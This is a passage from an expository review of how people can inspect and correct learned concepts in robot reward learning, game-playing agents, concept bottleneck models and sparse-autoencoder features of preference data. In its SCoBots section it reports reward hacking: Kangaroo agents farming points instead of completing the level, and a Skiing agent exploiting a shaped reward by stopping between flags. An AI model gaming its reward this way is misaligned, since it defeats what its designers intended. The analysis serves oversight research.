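and training minimises the loss

L = −Σ [y log P(s > s′) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(s > s′))]

The label y is 1 if s comes earlier than s′ in the same trace and 0 if it comes later. It is 0.5 if both states are starting points of traces or both are end points, since all traces should start at the same high value and end at the same low one. If the network gives the earlier state 0.9 and the later one 0.1, P is 0.69 and the pair adds 0.37 to the loss. If the values are reversed, the pair adds 1.17. For a pair labelled 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two values are equal.

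A few traces produce a lot of training data. Ten traces of 40 states each contain 7,800 ordered pairs, but only 90 pairs of two starting points or two end points, so the researchers repeated the latter and gave them more weight. Because every pair comes from the traces, the loss doesn't constrain the feature's values in the rest of the arm's reach, where they depend on how the network generalises.

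The arm then adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. If we treat the weights θ as costs, the update is

θ′ = θ − α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path))

where Φ adds up a feature along a path and α is the step size. If the push reduced the total for "near the laptop" from 6 to 2 and α is 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.4. The arm replans and now tends to avoid the laptop.

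### On the real arm and in simulation

Bobu and colleagues first had someone who knew the algorithm teach six features to a real arm with seven joints. They compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from the traces. Most closely resembled the intended features. The hardest, which penalised being above or between two objects, had only the right general shape. It improved when they cut the network's inputs from 27 coordinates to the nine that mattered, which suggests that the network had learned spurious correlations among the others.

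They then compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to represent the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, one relevant feature was missing. With any number of traces up to ten, FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward than those the other method learned from the same number of demonstrations, even though each demonstration contained more states than a trace. FERL's paths also scored better under the true reward across 100 pairs of start and goal positions.

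Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran their user study in simulation. Twelve people, all with a technical background, dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature, each person gave ten traces for each of three others: distance from the table, from the laptop and from a person. The features learned from these traces had far smaller errors than random functions. Their errors did not differ significantly from those of expert-taught features (p = 0.096), though a study of 12 people could easily miss a difference. With one feature missing, rewards that used these people's features still beat deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method had expert demonstrations from the real arm.

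*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to an arm that starts with no features. The user teaches each feature separately, then gives a few demonstrations that set the weights. With expert-taught features, this outperformed deep inverse reinforcement learning when the reward had two or three features, and did about as well on the simplest task, with one. With features taught by the 12 study participants, it had no reliable advantage. As before, deep inverse reinforcement learning had the benefit of expert data from the real arm. Still, the result fits the earlier arithmetic about several concepts entering an objective together, since a reward can tolerate one noisy feature among good ones more easily than a full set of noisy features.

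### Between learning the feature and using it

FERL goes directly from training the feature to updating the reward. The user can watch what the arm does next and push it again, but by then the feature is part of the objective.

After teaching a practice feature, the study participants saw a three-dimensional plot of it, and the researchers explained what had gone right and wrong. Participants could have tried again, but all 12 chose to move on. They saw plots of the three main features only after teaching all three, too late to stop any of them, and the researchers did not ask them to accept or reject any. Seeing the plots tended to strengthen their belief that they had taught well. The paper does not report whether the people with the worst features noticed anything wrong. However, those who did better than average on all three features were already more confident before they saw the plots,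 so people's own judgement was a partial guide to quality.

In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues leave accepting or rejecting a learned feature to future work and suggest two ways to do it. The first is to use the confidence test to check whether the enlarged set of features explains the user's input. This would catch a useless feature, but a wrong feature could pass if it is correlated with the right one. The second is to show the user the learned function, or examples of the behaviour it produces, and let them decide.

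### What a heat map would show

The plots in these studies colour the hand's position at all 10,000 test states, so they cover places no trace went near. If the network had learned a second peak over an empty corner of the table, the user could see it. But the objects stay in place in these plots, so the user would miss a very plausible error that shows only when the objects move.

Suppose the correct feature is 1 directly above the laptop and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 30 cm. The laptop stays at the 0 cm mark in every trace, and the network learns "near the 0 cm mark" instead of "near the laptop".

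| Laptop | Robot's hand | Correct value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 0 cm | 15 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 cm | 50 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 50 cm | 50 cm | 1 | 0 |
| 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 | 1 |

A heat map with the laptop in its original place looks correct, and a careful user would approve the feature. But once somebody moves the laptop to 50 cm, the arm carries coffee over it and steers around the empty spot where it used to be. A second heat map with the laptop moved would expose the error, but somebody has to think of moving it. Bobu and colleagues avoided the problem in one experiment by giving traces with the laptop in various places.

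Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found this error in practice. They put a cup beside the laptop and gave traces in which only the robot moved. Every model they tested, including FERL's, learned high values near where the laptop and cup had first stood, and none connected the feature to the laptop. They then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop. A model that used the hand's position relative to each object now learned something close to the correct feature, while FERL's still failed. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

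A flat heat map shows the feature's average over many heights at each point, so it can hide heights where the feature is wrong. If the feature is correctly 1 at 90% of the states above the laptop but drops to 0 at the highest 10%, the map shows 0.9 instead of 1, and few people would notice the difference in colour. An abstraction of a reward can hide one valuable square in the same way.

Even a visible difference from the intended feature may not be a mistake. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, repeated three of the FERL lessons on another arm, both physically and in virtual reality. The region that the arm learned to avoid around a person was wider than the researchers' formula specified. They attributed this to the teacher's preference for more space. Only the teacher can confirm whether the difference was intended,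 which is a good reason to show them the map.

### One concept at a time

Teaching concepts separately makes each one small enough to test. A user knows roughly what a map of "near the laptop" should look like, but would struggle to say the same for a whole reward. Separate features also make it easier to find the faulty one if the arm misbehaves. Traces include states that good demonstrations avoid, such as coffee over a keyboard, so the arm gets direct evidence about them.

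The main drawback is that the user has to know what is missing. The study did not test whether users could work this out, because the researchers chose the features and described them to the 12 participants. Some concerns, such as comfort, may be too vague to demonstrate with a trace. Teaching also takes effort. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) allowed for ten traces per missing feature when it used FERL as a comparison. Some preferences also depend on a combination of conditions. Ngui, McBeth and Amato tried to teach an arm to avoid the laptop only when the arm was carrying an open cup. FERL's network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups.

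Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied a related problem where the robot has the right feature but past demonstrations have not shown how much it matters. Their method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, a sign that the demonstrator may not have been paying attention to them. The robot then names the feature and requests new demonstrations. Twelve people gave demonstrations to a real arm with no guidance, after watching the robot act on what it had learned, or after the robot named the uncertain feature. In this study, the robot always named the right feature.

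Naming the feature improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions made it slightly worse (−0.018 without guidance and −0.016 after watching). Much of the advantage arose because the learning algorithm could assume that people were concentrating on the named feature. When the researchers applied the same assumption to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But people who had watched the robot often emphasised the wrong feature in their demonstrations, which counts against the 2022 suggestion that users could judge a learned feature from examples of behaviour. Five of the 12 people still preferred watching the robot, and another five preferred being told the feature.

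A robot can name only features it already has. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks about people's preferences on underspecified features, but it also assumes a list of candidate features. Spoken corrections can supply new features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model writes code for a laptop feature, broadens it to all electronics and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In simple navigation tests, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the task needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed a broader one.

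Features written as code would be easier to inspect than a neural network, since each has a name and the user could ask which objects it covers. But the language model edits the features without the user's approval, and the user judges the result by watching the robot move. A user who wants coffee kept away from a laptop may not want the arm to avoid every phone and calculator on the table. A list of what the broader feature covers would let them object before the arm used it.

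## Removing concepts from a Pong player

If people can read the list of quantities an agent acts on, they can delete the ones that should not matter. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes video-game players that allow this, called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. They base every action on named concepts, such as the distance between a paddle and the ball. In Pong, the researchers found that an agent with an excellent score was mostly following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When they trained an agent without information about the opponent, it scored just as well.

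The reward in Pong was the game's own score, so the deleted concept had affected the agent's actions but was not part of its objective. In other games, the researchers also used concepts to write extra rewards.

### From pixels to a decision tree

In a concept bottleneck model, like those that sorted birds and emails in the earlier studies, a concept predictor g processes the input x, and a second function f computes the answer ŷ from the result:

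ŷ = f(g(x))

In a game, the model's answer is an action, and the right action depends on how objects relate to one another. SCoBots therefore compute their concepts in two steps. They first turn the screen into a list of objects, which in Pong are the ball, the two paddles and the two scores. Each object has properties such as position, previous position, size and colour. SCoBots then apply fixed functions that people have chosen to get relations such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.

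A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers. The VIPER algorithm then trains a decision tree to imitate the network, and the tree plays the game. Each branch of the tree is a comparison that a person can read. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right in one situation because its signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

Software called OCAtari read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the agents did not have to learn to see the objects and the concepts were almost exact. To imitate a worse detector, the researchers made the software miss 5% of objects and added random errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Versions of the agents that kept the neural network still learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

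### What the agent was tracking

The Pong tree based its moves largely on the vertical distance between the two paddles. One comparison in Delfosse and colleagues' diagram tests whether this distance is more than 24. Other comparisons involve the ball, but in the situation the researchers examined, the agent seemed to largely ignore it.

This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The researchers let a random player run for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. They suggest that the agent preferred the paddle because the ball flickers, which makes it a less reliable guide.

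The problem did not show in ordinary play because the ball and the opponent's paddle were almost always at the same height. Saliency maps did not reveal it either. Maps of standard deep networks, which learn from the pixels, highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect for a good player, but did not show that the network would fail without the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse and colleagues checked their reading of the tree using a version of Pong in which the opponent still plays but is invisible. Scores for both the deep networks and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained SCoBots without it.

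| Agent | Average score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About random |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | About random |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Random play gets −20.7, and the human reference score is 14.6. The difference between the scores of 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs. It also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent, because the researchers deleted colours, speeds and several other concepts at the same time. The game with the invisible opponent is much better evidence that the deletion worked.

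Deleting only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough. When the researchers removed all relations, the decision trees got worse in six of the nine games they tested, but the neural networks got noticeably worse in only one. A network can work out a distance from two positions, which a tree cannot easily do. Removing the opponent as an object took away its position as well as the distance. A reviewer who deletes a concept therefore has to consider what else the agent could use to reconstruct it, since the bird classifiers replaced "beach" with "water".

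### Who did the inspecting

Delfosse and colleagues inspected the trees and chose the deletions themselves. They had designed the concepts and could test their suspicion in a modified game. They recruited no other reviewers and, unlike the researchers who put shortcuts into image models, did not plant faults to see how many of them people would find. The case shows that a gate can work, but not how often it would.

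The paper does contain a hint about false rejection. In all nine games, the researchers pruned concepts they considered unimportant, and in Boxing the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. The concepts removed there included the fighters' previous positions and velocities, and some of what was removed was probably useful. The paper's text lists Boxing among the games in which SCoBots beat deep networks, but in its table of scores only the unpruned agent beats the deep network, which scored 90.3.

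### Using the concepts as rewards

Delfosse and colleagues also added a weighted sum of the same concepts to the game's own reward. A person chooses the weights.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learned to stay there and punch. The researchers added a reward for moving along each floor in the right direction and a smaller one for moving up. Agents trained with these rewards completed the level every time.

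Skiing gives a penalty for elapsed time at every step and a large reward at the end for the flags passed. Agents struggle to connect that final reward with steering between the flags. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. Like the 0.3 for entering a square in the earlier grid example, this term rewarded the agent for being in a good place without requiring it to go anywhere. Adding a reward for speed fixed the problem.

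| Game | All concepts | Guided | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo (extra reward) | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing (extra reward) | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

"Guided" agents had fewer concepts and, where marked, an extra reward. The paper says the guided Skiing agents reached human scores, though a score of −6,530 is about 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

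In Pong, the researchers also tried rewarding the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. A beginner then hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230, and agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent.

In Skiing, the agent exploited the reward built from "distance to the flag" even though the concept meant exactly what its name suggested. This failure matters for an inspection gate because a reviewer would have been right to accept that description.

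### When a concept carries more than its name

SCoBots calculate their concepts with fixed formulas from nearly exact positions, but most concept bottleneck models learn theirs. A learned concept can carry information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call *concept leakage*. If later parts of the model use this extra information, a reviewer who approves the named concept also approves the use of information they have not seen.

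Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's outputs. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

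This happened because the first network's outputs were probabilities. It might give a 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, because the two look alike, and give a 0 only a 0.1% chance. Both round to "no", but the difference helps separate an odd digit from an even one. The first network had not been trained on the odd-or-even task, so training the two parts separately does not prevent leakage.

A second experiment showed how leakage can make up for a missing concept. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were true. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model only two of the concepts and trained both of its parts together. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half.

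With the true values of two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875. Half of the "yes" cases have both concepts true, and the other half have one true and one false. Half of the "no" cases also have one true and one false. A random pair of one "yes" and one "no" case is therefore indistinguishable a quarter of the time, and guessing gets half of those wrong, which gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because its values for the two concepts also contained hidden information about the third.

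### Measuring and reducing leakage

A common measure compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much its true value reveals:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c its true value and y the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing a concept reduces that uncertainty. A score of 0.05 means the prediction removes an extra 5% of the uncertainty.

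*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A reviewer who took the low score as a sign of safety would have approved concepts that the model wasn't using to predict the answer. The measure would also have missed the fault in Pong, because the opponent's true position does reveal where the ball is.

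The obvious remedy, rounding each concept to yes or no before the model uses it, removes the small differences between probabilities. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information about the digits. In *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for these models, rounded concepts leaked less than probabilities but often made the models less accurate and harder to train. Some models in the tests predicted their concepts accurately while relying on the wrong parts of the image.

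Mahinpei and colleagues tried two other remedies. They gave the model a spare, unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot did not reliably learn it, and the labelled concepts still leaked information. They also tested a method that makes the concepts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still contain a lot of information about one another. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a more general approach, the information bottleneck, which is meant to keep all the information about a concept and discard the rest.

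Some newer models leak less. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance, or 10% on a task with ten classes. Its model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier one that builds its concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled values identified 73.3%.

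Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model to give good answers when all its named concepts were replaced with their true values. After this training, correcting the model's concepts improved its predictions. On average, about 4.3 of the five values it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the other model's top five. Two training runs of the model without leakage agreed on about 4.5 of the five.

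This is a good argument for a bird classifier, where accuracy matters most and people can check the species. It is weaker for a gate, because the extra 26 percentage points come largely from information that no reviewer has examined. If a Pong agent had 500 unlabelled values, deleting the opponent from its named concepts might achieve nothing, since the unlabelled values could still include the opponent's position.

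Correcting only some of a model's concepts can also make it worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested bird-classification models with 50 named concepts and extra unlabelled values. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the model's loss rose above its starting value at some point in 91.2% of these sequences. Penalising corrections that raise the loss reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The harm was usually small, but a reviewer who corrects only a few concepts cannot assume that the model has improved.

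### Leaving the labels to a language model

Training an agent to recognise concepts can require millions of labels, far more than people could supply. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number to 500 or fewer in three simple environments, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. The method trains several concept predictors and selects the game states on which they disagree most for labelling. It alternates between improving the predictors and improving the agent's play, so that the labels cover situations a better player reaches.

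The researchers also replaced the human labeller with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can read images. The agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple grid games, but less than 25% in Boxing, Pong and a pole-balancing task. GPT-4o mislabelled 87% of the concepts in Pong, where a position can have hundreds of values and some quantities require comparing several frames. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

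However, the labels only record what is on the screen. Even if a labeller had reported the opponent's position correctly in every frame, the agent could still have learned to follow the opponent.

### Choosing the concepts automatically

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates the choice of which concepts an agent may use, though people or a language model still supply the candidate concepts. By its criterion, a concept is relevant to a decision if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

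To measure this, the method uses Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The distance between two states is the largest difference for any action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Suppose moving up is worth 0.9 and moving down 0.1 when the ball is above the paddle, and the reverse when it is below. The distance between these states is 0.8, so a player that confused them could choose a much worse move. The algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, searches for a fixed number of concepts that minimize the total distance between confused states. It also tries to separate at least 75% of the pairs of states that call for different actions.

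Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward an agent can lose because of the selection. If ε is the largest distance between any two states that share the same concept values, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 200, although an agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step can collect at most 100 in total discounted reward.

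In experiments, the method chose a quarter of the candidate concepts. When the agent knew the concepts' true values, the method beat the best of three simpler selection methods in four of five environments, by 159% in pole balancing, 44% in a simulation of blood glucose control, 28% in a grid game and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. When the agent had to predict the concepts from images, either the method or a variant designed for noisy predictions was best or close to the maximum in all four environments tested.

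The researchers also compared the algorithm with human selection on a standard set of 312 bird concepts, from which most earlier studies use the same 112. The algorithm picked the same 112. A much simpler method, which picks the concepts that vary most between images, also picked them, so the match is weak evidence for the new criterion.

The criterion poses a difficulty for human inspection because it measures whether a concept is useful, and the opponent's paddle was very useful. The 228 candidate concepts for Pong include the opponent's position and speed. In ordinary games, "the opponent is above my paddle" separates the states almost as well as "the ball is above my paddle", so the criterion favors the ball only slightly. The algorithm also takes its Q values from an agent already trained without concepts, and in Delfosse and colleagues' tests such agents failed when the opponent disappeared.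 A shorter list would be easier for a person to read, but they would still have to notice the opponent's paddle on it and ask why it was there.

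## Experts rate features found in preference data and in training logs

People had written every concept that the Pong player could use, so each one had the right name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes concepts that nobody has listed in advance, and a language model usually names them, so a reviewer has to judge both the concept and its name. Experts rated concepts produced this way in two recent studies. In the first, three researchers reviewed 47 concepts and rated all of them interpretable, but nobody had planted a bad concept to test whether they would reject it. The second study also tested whether the concepts helped people make predictions, and the kind that experts had rated highest did worst on that test.

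### Listing what a preference dataset rewards

To collect preference data, developers show people a prompt with two answers and record which they prefer. A reward model can learn to predict these choices without revealing the reasons for them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to list the concepts that these preferences favor, so a reviewer could object to one before a reward model learns it.

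The first step finds how the answers differ. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. An SAE then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. SAEs for language models often have tens of thousands of features, but here adding more mostly produced duplicates. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of what the feature represents, such as emojis, and negative if the second does.

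In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with very high values of a feature and writes a short label, such as "uses emojis". Most labels for SAE features are likewise based on top-activating examples. The model writes five candidate labels, each from a different sample of pairs, and the researchers keep the one that scores best on a test described below.

The third step relates each feature to people's choices with a logistic regression:

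P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns any number into a probability. People often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ, β would include some of the effect of length when a feature is common in long answers. The researchers convert β into a change in *win rate*, the share of comparisons that an answer with the feature wins. They don't claim that the feature causes people's choices, but a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

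### Scoring a label

A second language model tests each label by reading it alongside a pair of answers, without seeing the feature's value. It annotates the pair +1 if the label fits the first answer better, −1 if it fits the second better and 0 if it fits neither. The label's *fidelity* is the correlation between these annotations and the feature's values. If the values for four pairs were 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the annotations were +1, +1, −1 and 0, the fidelity would be 0.76.

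Movva and colleagues computed fidelity on 300 new pairs per label and kept the features whose correlation was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features. This is a low bar, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. A label with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. According to the paper, most features scored well above this threshold, but a reviewer should still ask for the score and not only whether the label passed.

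The test also uses only pairs in which the feature is active, so a label that is too broad can score high, as "dog" did for the supposed Dalmatian unit. The researchers acknowledge that short labels are incomplete and recommend reading answers with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

Another check used 5,000 pairs for which people had written down the reasons for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The labels clearly carry information about people's reasons, but a label can easily seem to match an explanation even when its feature is inactive.

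### Refusals, sustainability and what the list leaves out

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. For five of them, they compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, which is a lot for a list of 32 items. The figure varied widely between datasets. It was 93% for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and 30% for HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. A reviewer who approved every feature found in HH-RLHF would have examined less than a third of what a reward model can learn from it.

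In Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. Since the researchers randomized the order of the two answers, an answer that refused would win about 35% of the time against one of equal length that did not. Where the feature was strongest, one answer was usually right to refuse a toxic request and the other often complied. People overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied.

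Movva and colleagues then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of this feature and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 37 percentage points as 37%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original data had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Its scores on other subjects did not fall significantly.

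This experiment is better evidence for the label than any rating. If the feature had tracked something unrelated to refusals, reversing those choices would probably not have made the reward model safer. But the experiment tested only one feature, which the researchers had picked because its effect was large and plainly undesirable.

A second example shows how an accurate label can still mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. People seem to have disliked these answers because the environmental advice was irrelevant. Someone who asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event was told to rent one or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to look for a host that used renewable energy. A reviewer who saw only the label might conclude that the people who made the choices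 didn't care about the environment, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

A reward model could make the same mistake as the reviewer and penalise mentions of sustainability even when a user asks about it. To learn which mentions are relevant, the model needs data that include some answers where sustainability is relevant, and neither accepting nor rejecting the concept would provide them.

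Approval in one dataset also doesn't carry over to another. Jokes raised the win rate in Chatbot Arena and in a Reddit dataset but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, so a reviewer would have to check the mixture as well as each dataset in it.

### What 47 out of 47 can show

Movva and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects in each of five datasets and dropped three that did not predict choices once the others were included. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project answered two yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 47: whether its meaning was clear, and whether it helped them understand what people prefer and was worth exploring further. By majority vote, they rated all 47 features interpretable and 41 helpful.

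A majority needed only two of the three raters, so the raters may have disagreed about some features. More importantly, the study can't give a false-acceptance rate, because none of the 47 features was known to be bad. All of them had already passed the fidelity test and predicted people's choices, so most may well have been sound. If all 47 were sound, a careful rater would give the same ratings as a careless one who approves everything.

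The second possibility is plausible because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions. The researchers could have tested for it by giving ten features false labels. If the raters had rejected all ten, we could be 95% confident that they accept fewer than 26% of such labels.

But the raters' question gave them no way to reject a false label. If the labels "uses emojis" and "refuses user's request" were swapped, both would still be clear. A rater would have to see or predict the features' values for some answers to notice the swap. The question was also about other people's preferences, whereas people who edit a profile of their own preferences can at least compare each concept with what they want.

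The researchers fairly describe this rating exercise as a "sniff test". The helpfulness ratings are somewhat more informative, since six features failed. But they record whether an expert would want to investigate a concept, and an expert might reasonably want to investigate one that turns out to be false.

### Concepts from a training run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked experts similar questions and then tested whether the concepts were useful. They had trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. Two training runs produced 6,400 records of play, and the agent improved in only one of the runs.

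To find out how the agent's behaviour had changed during the successful run, the researchers gave its records to a different language model, Gemma 3, for which an SAE with about 262,000 features already existed. They looked for features that became more or less active as training went on. A language model labelled these features, rated how interesting they were and grouped similar ones. One group concerned the agent's habit of writing like an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon. As an alternative to the SAE, other language models summarised the records and used the summaries to propose 14 ways the agent's behaviour might have changed.

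Three developers of the training environment rated 54 of these hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They judged whether each was worth exploring and whether they could "easily and unambiguously" apply it to new examples. Hypotheses from summaries got the highest ratings on both questions, closely followed by grouped SAE features, with single SAE features rated lower.

An automated test then measured whether the hypotheses were useful. A language model read two short excerpts, one from the first five batches of training and one from the last five, and had to identify which came earlier. It did this with and without a hypothesis, such as "the agent increasingly issues ultimatums". A hypothesis that describes a real change should improve the model's accuracy. Of the grouped SAE features, 26 out of 29 improved it significantly, compared with 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses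 from summaries.

The researchers chose excerpts in a way that makes this test easier than it sounds. For a hypothesis that a behaviour increases during training, they took the late excerpt from places where the behaviour occurred and the early one at random. If the agent had issued ultimatums equally often throughout training, the late excerpt would still always contain one and the early excerpt usually would not, so the false hypothesis that ultimatums increased would lead to the right answer. In a version where the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average improvement was about the same, at 7 or 8 points, which suggests that the selection does not explain the whole effect.

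### Did highly rated concepts help people?

In the second user study, 32 volunteers did the same task with 12 grouped SAE features and 6 hypotheses from summaries. Each person judged five pairs of excerpts without help and then the same five with a hypothesis. Without help, they were right 48% of the time, about chance.

Some hypotheses greatly improved people's accuracy, which rose to 100% for one about the agent claiming "spheres" of territory and to 83% for one about the imperial persona. Others lowered it. Accuracy fell to 20% for a hypothesis about diplomacy in foreign languages, where several of the excerpts contained no foreign language, and to 0% for the hypothesis, taken from the summaries, that the agent had less and less trouble submitting its orders.

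| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: interpretable | Helped a language model | Helped people | Average change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 | −16.5 points |
| Grouped SAE features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 | +9.1 points |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | Not tested | Not tested |

The last column is a simple average over the hypotheses from each source. Results for single hypotheses are very rough because the study collected only 277 responses, about eight per hypothesis with help and eight without. With eight answers, chance alone would typically move accuracy by 18 points. The averages are more reliable. On average, the hypotheses that experts found most helpful and easiest to apply made people's predictions worse.

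Yan and colleagues report the expert ratings by source rather than by hypothesis, so we can't tell whether the better-rated SAE features were also more useful. A language model's ratings of the grouped features matched the experts' judgments of helpfulness 95% of the time. Developers could therefore use a language model to predict what experts would approve fairly well, but they still wouldn't know which concepts people can use.

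The experts may still have been right about some of the summaries. One hypothesis was that the agent had become less likely to collapse and be eliminated early in the game. That would be worth knowing, but nobody can see it in an excerpt of 250 *tokens* (the words and parts of words that a language model reads). The researchers make the same point about hypotheses that describe long-term strategy. All three hypotheses about something that decreased lowered people's accuracy, perhaps because people had to remember to pick the excerpt without the behaviour.

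Neither explanation is much help to a reviewer deciding whether a concept should enter an agent's objective, because the reviewer also has to apply a short description to particular cases. The experts had said they could do this easily, but in the only test, other people given the same kind of description mostly could not. Those people were volunteers who spent about ten minutes on the task, though, and the developers themselves might have done better.

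The researchers also gave an untrained agent ten of the hypotheses as advice. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.006. However, the reported averages and spreads, with the stated ten games per condition, give a p-value of about 0.06, so the improvement could be chance. The advice also mixed hypotheses that had helped people with some that had not, such as taking more risks, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

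### Good scores from random networks

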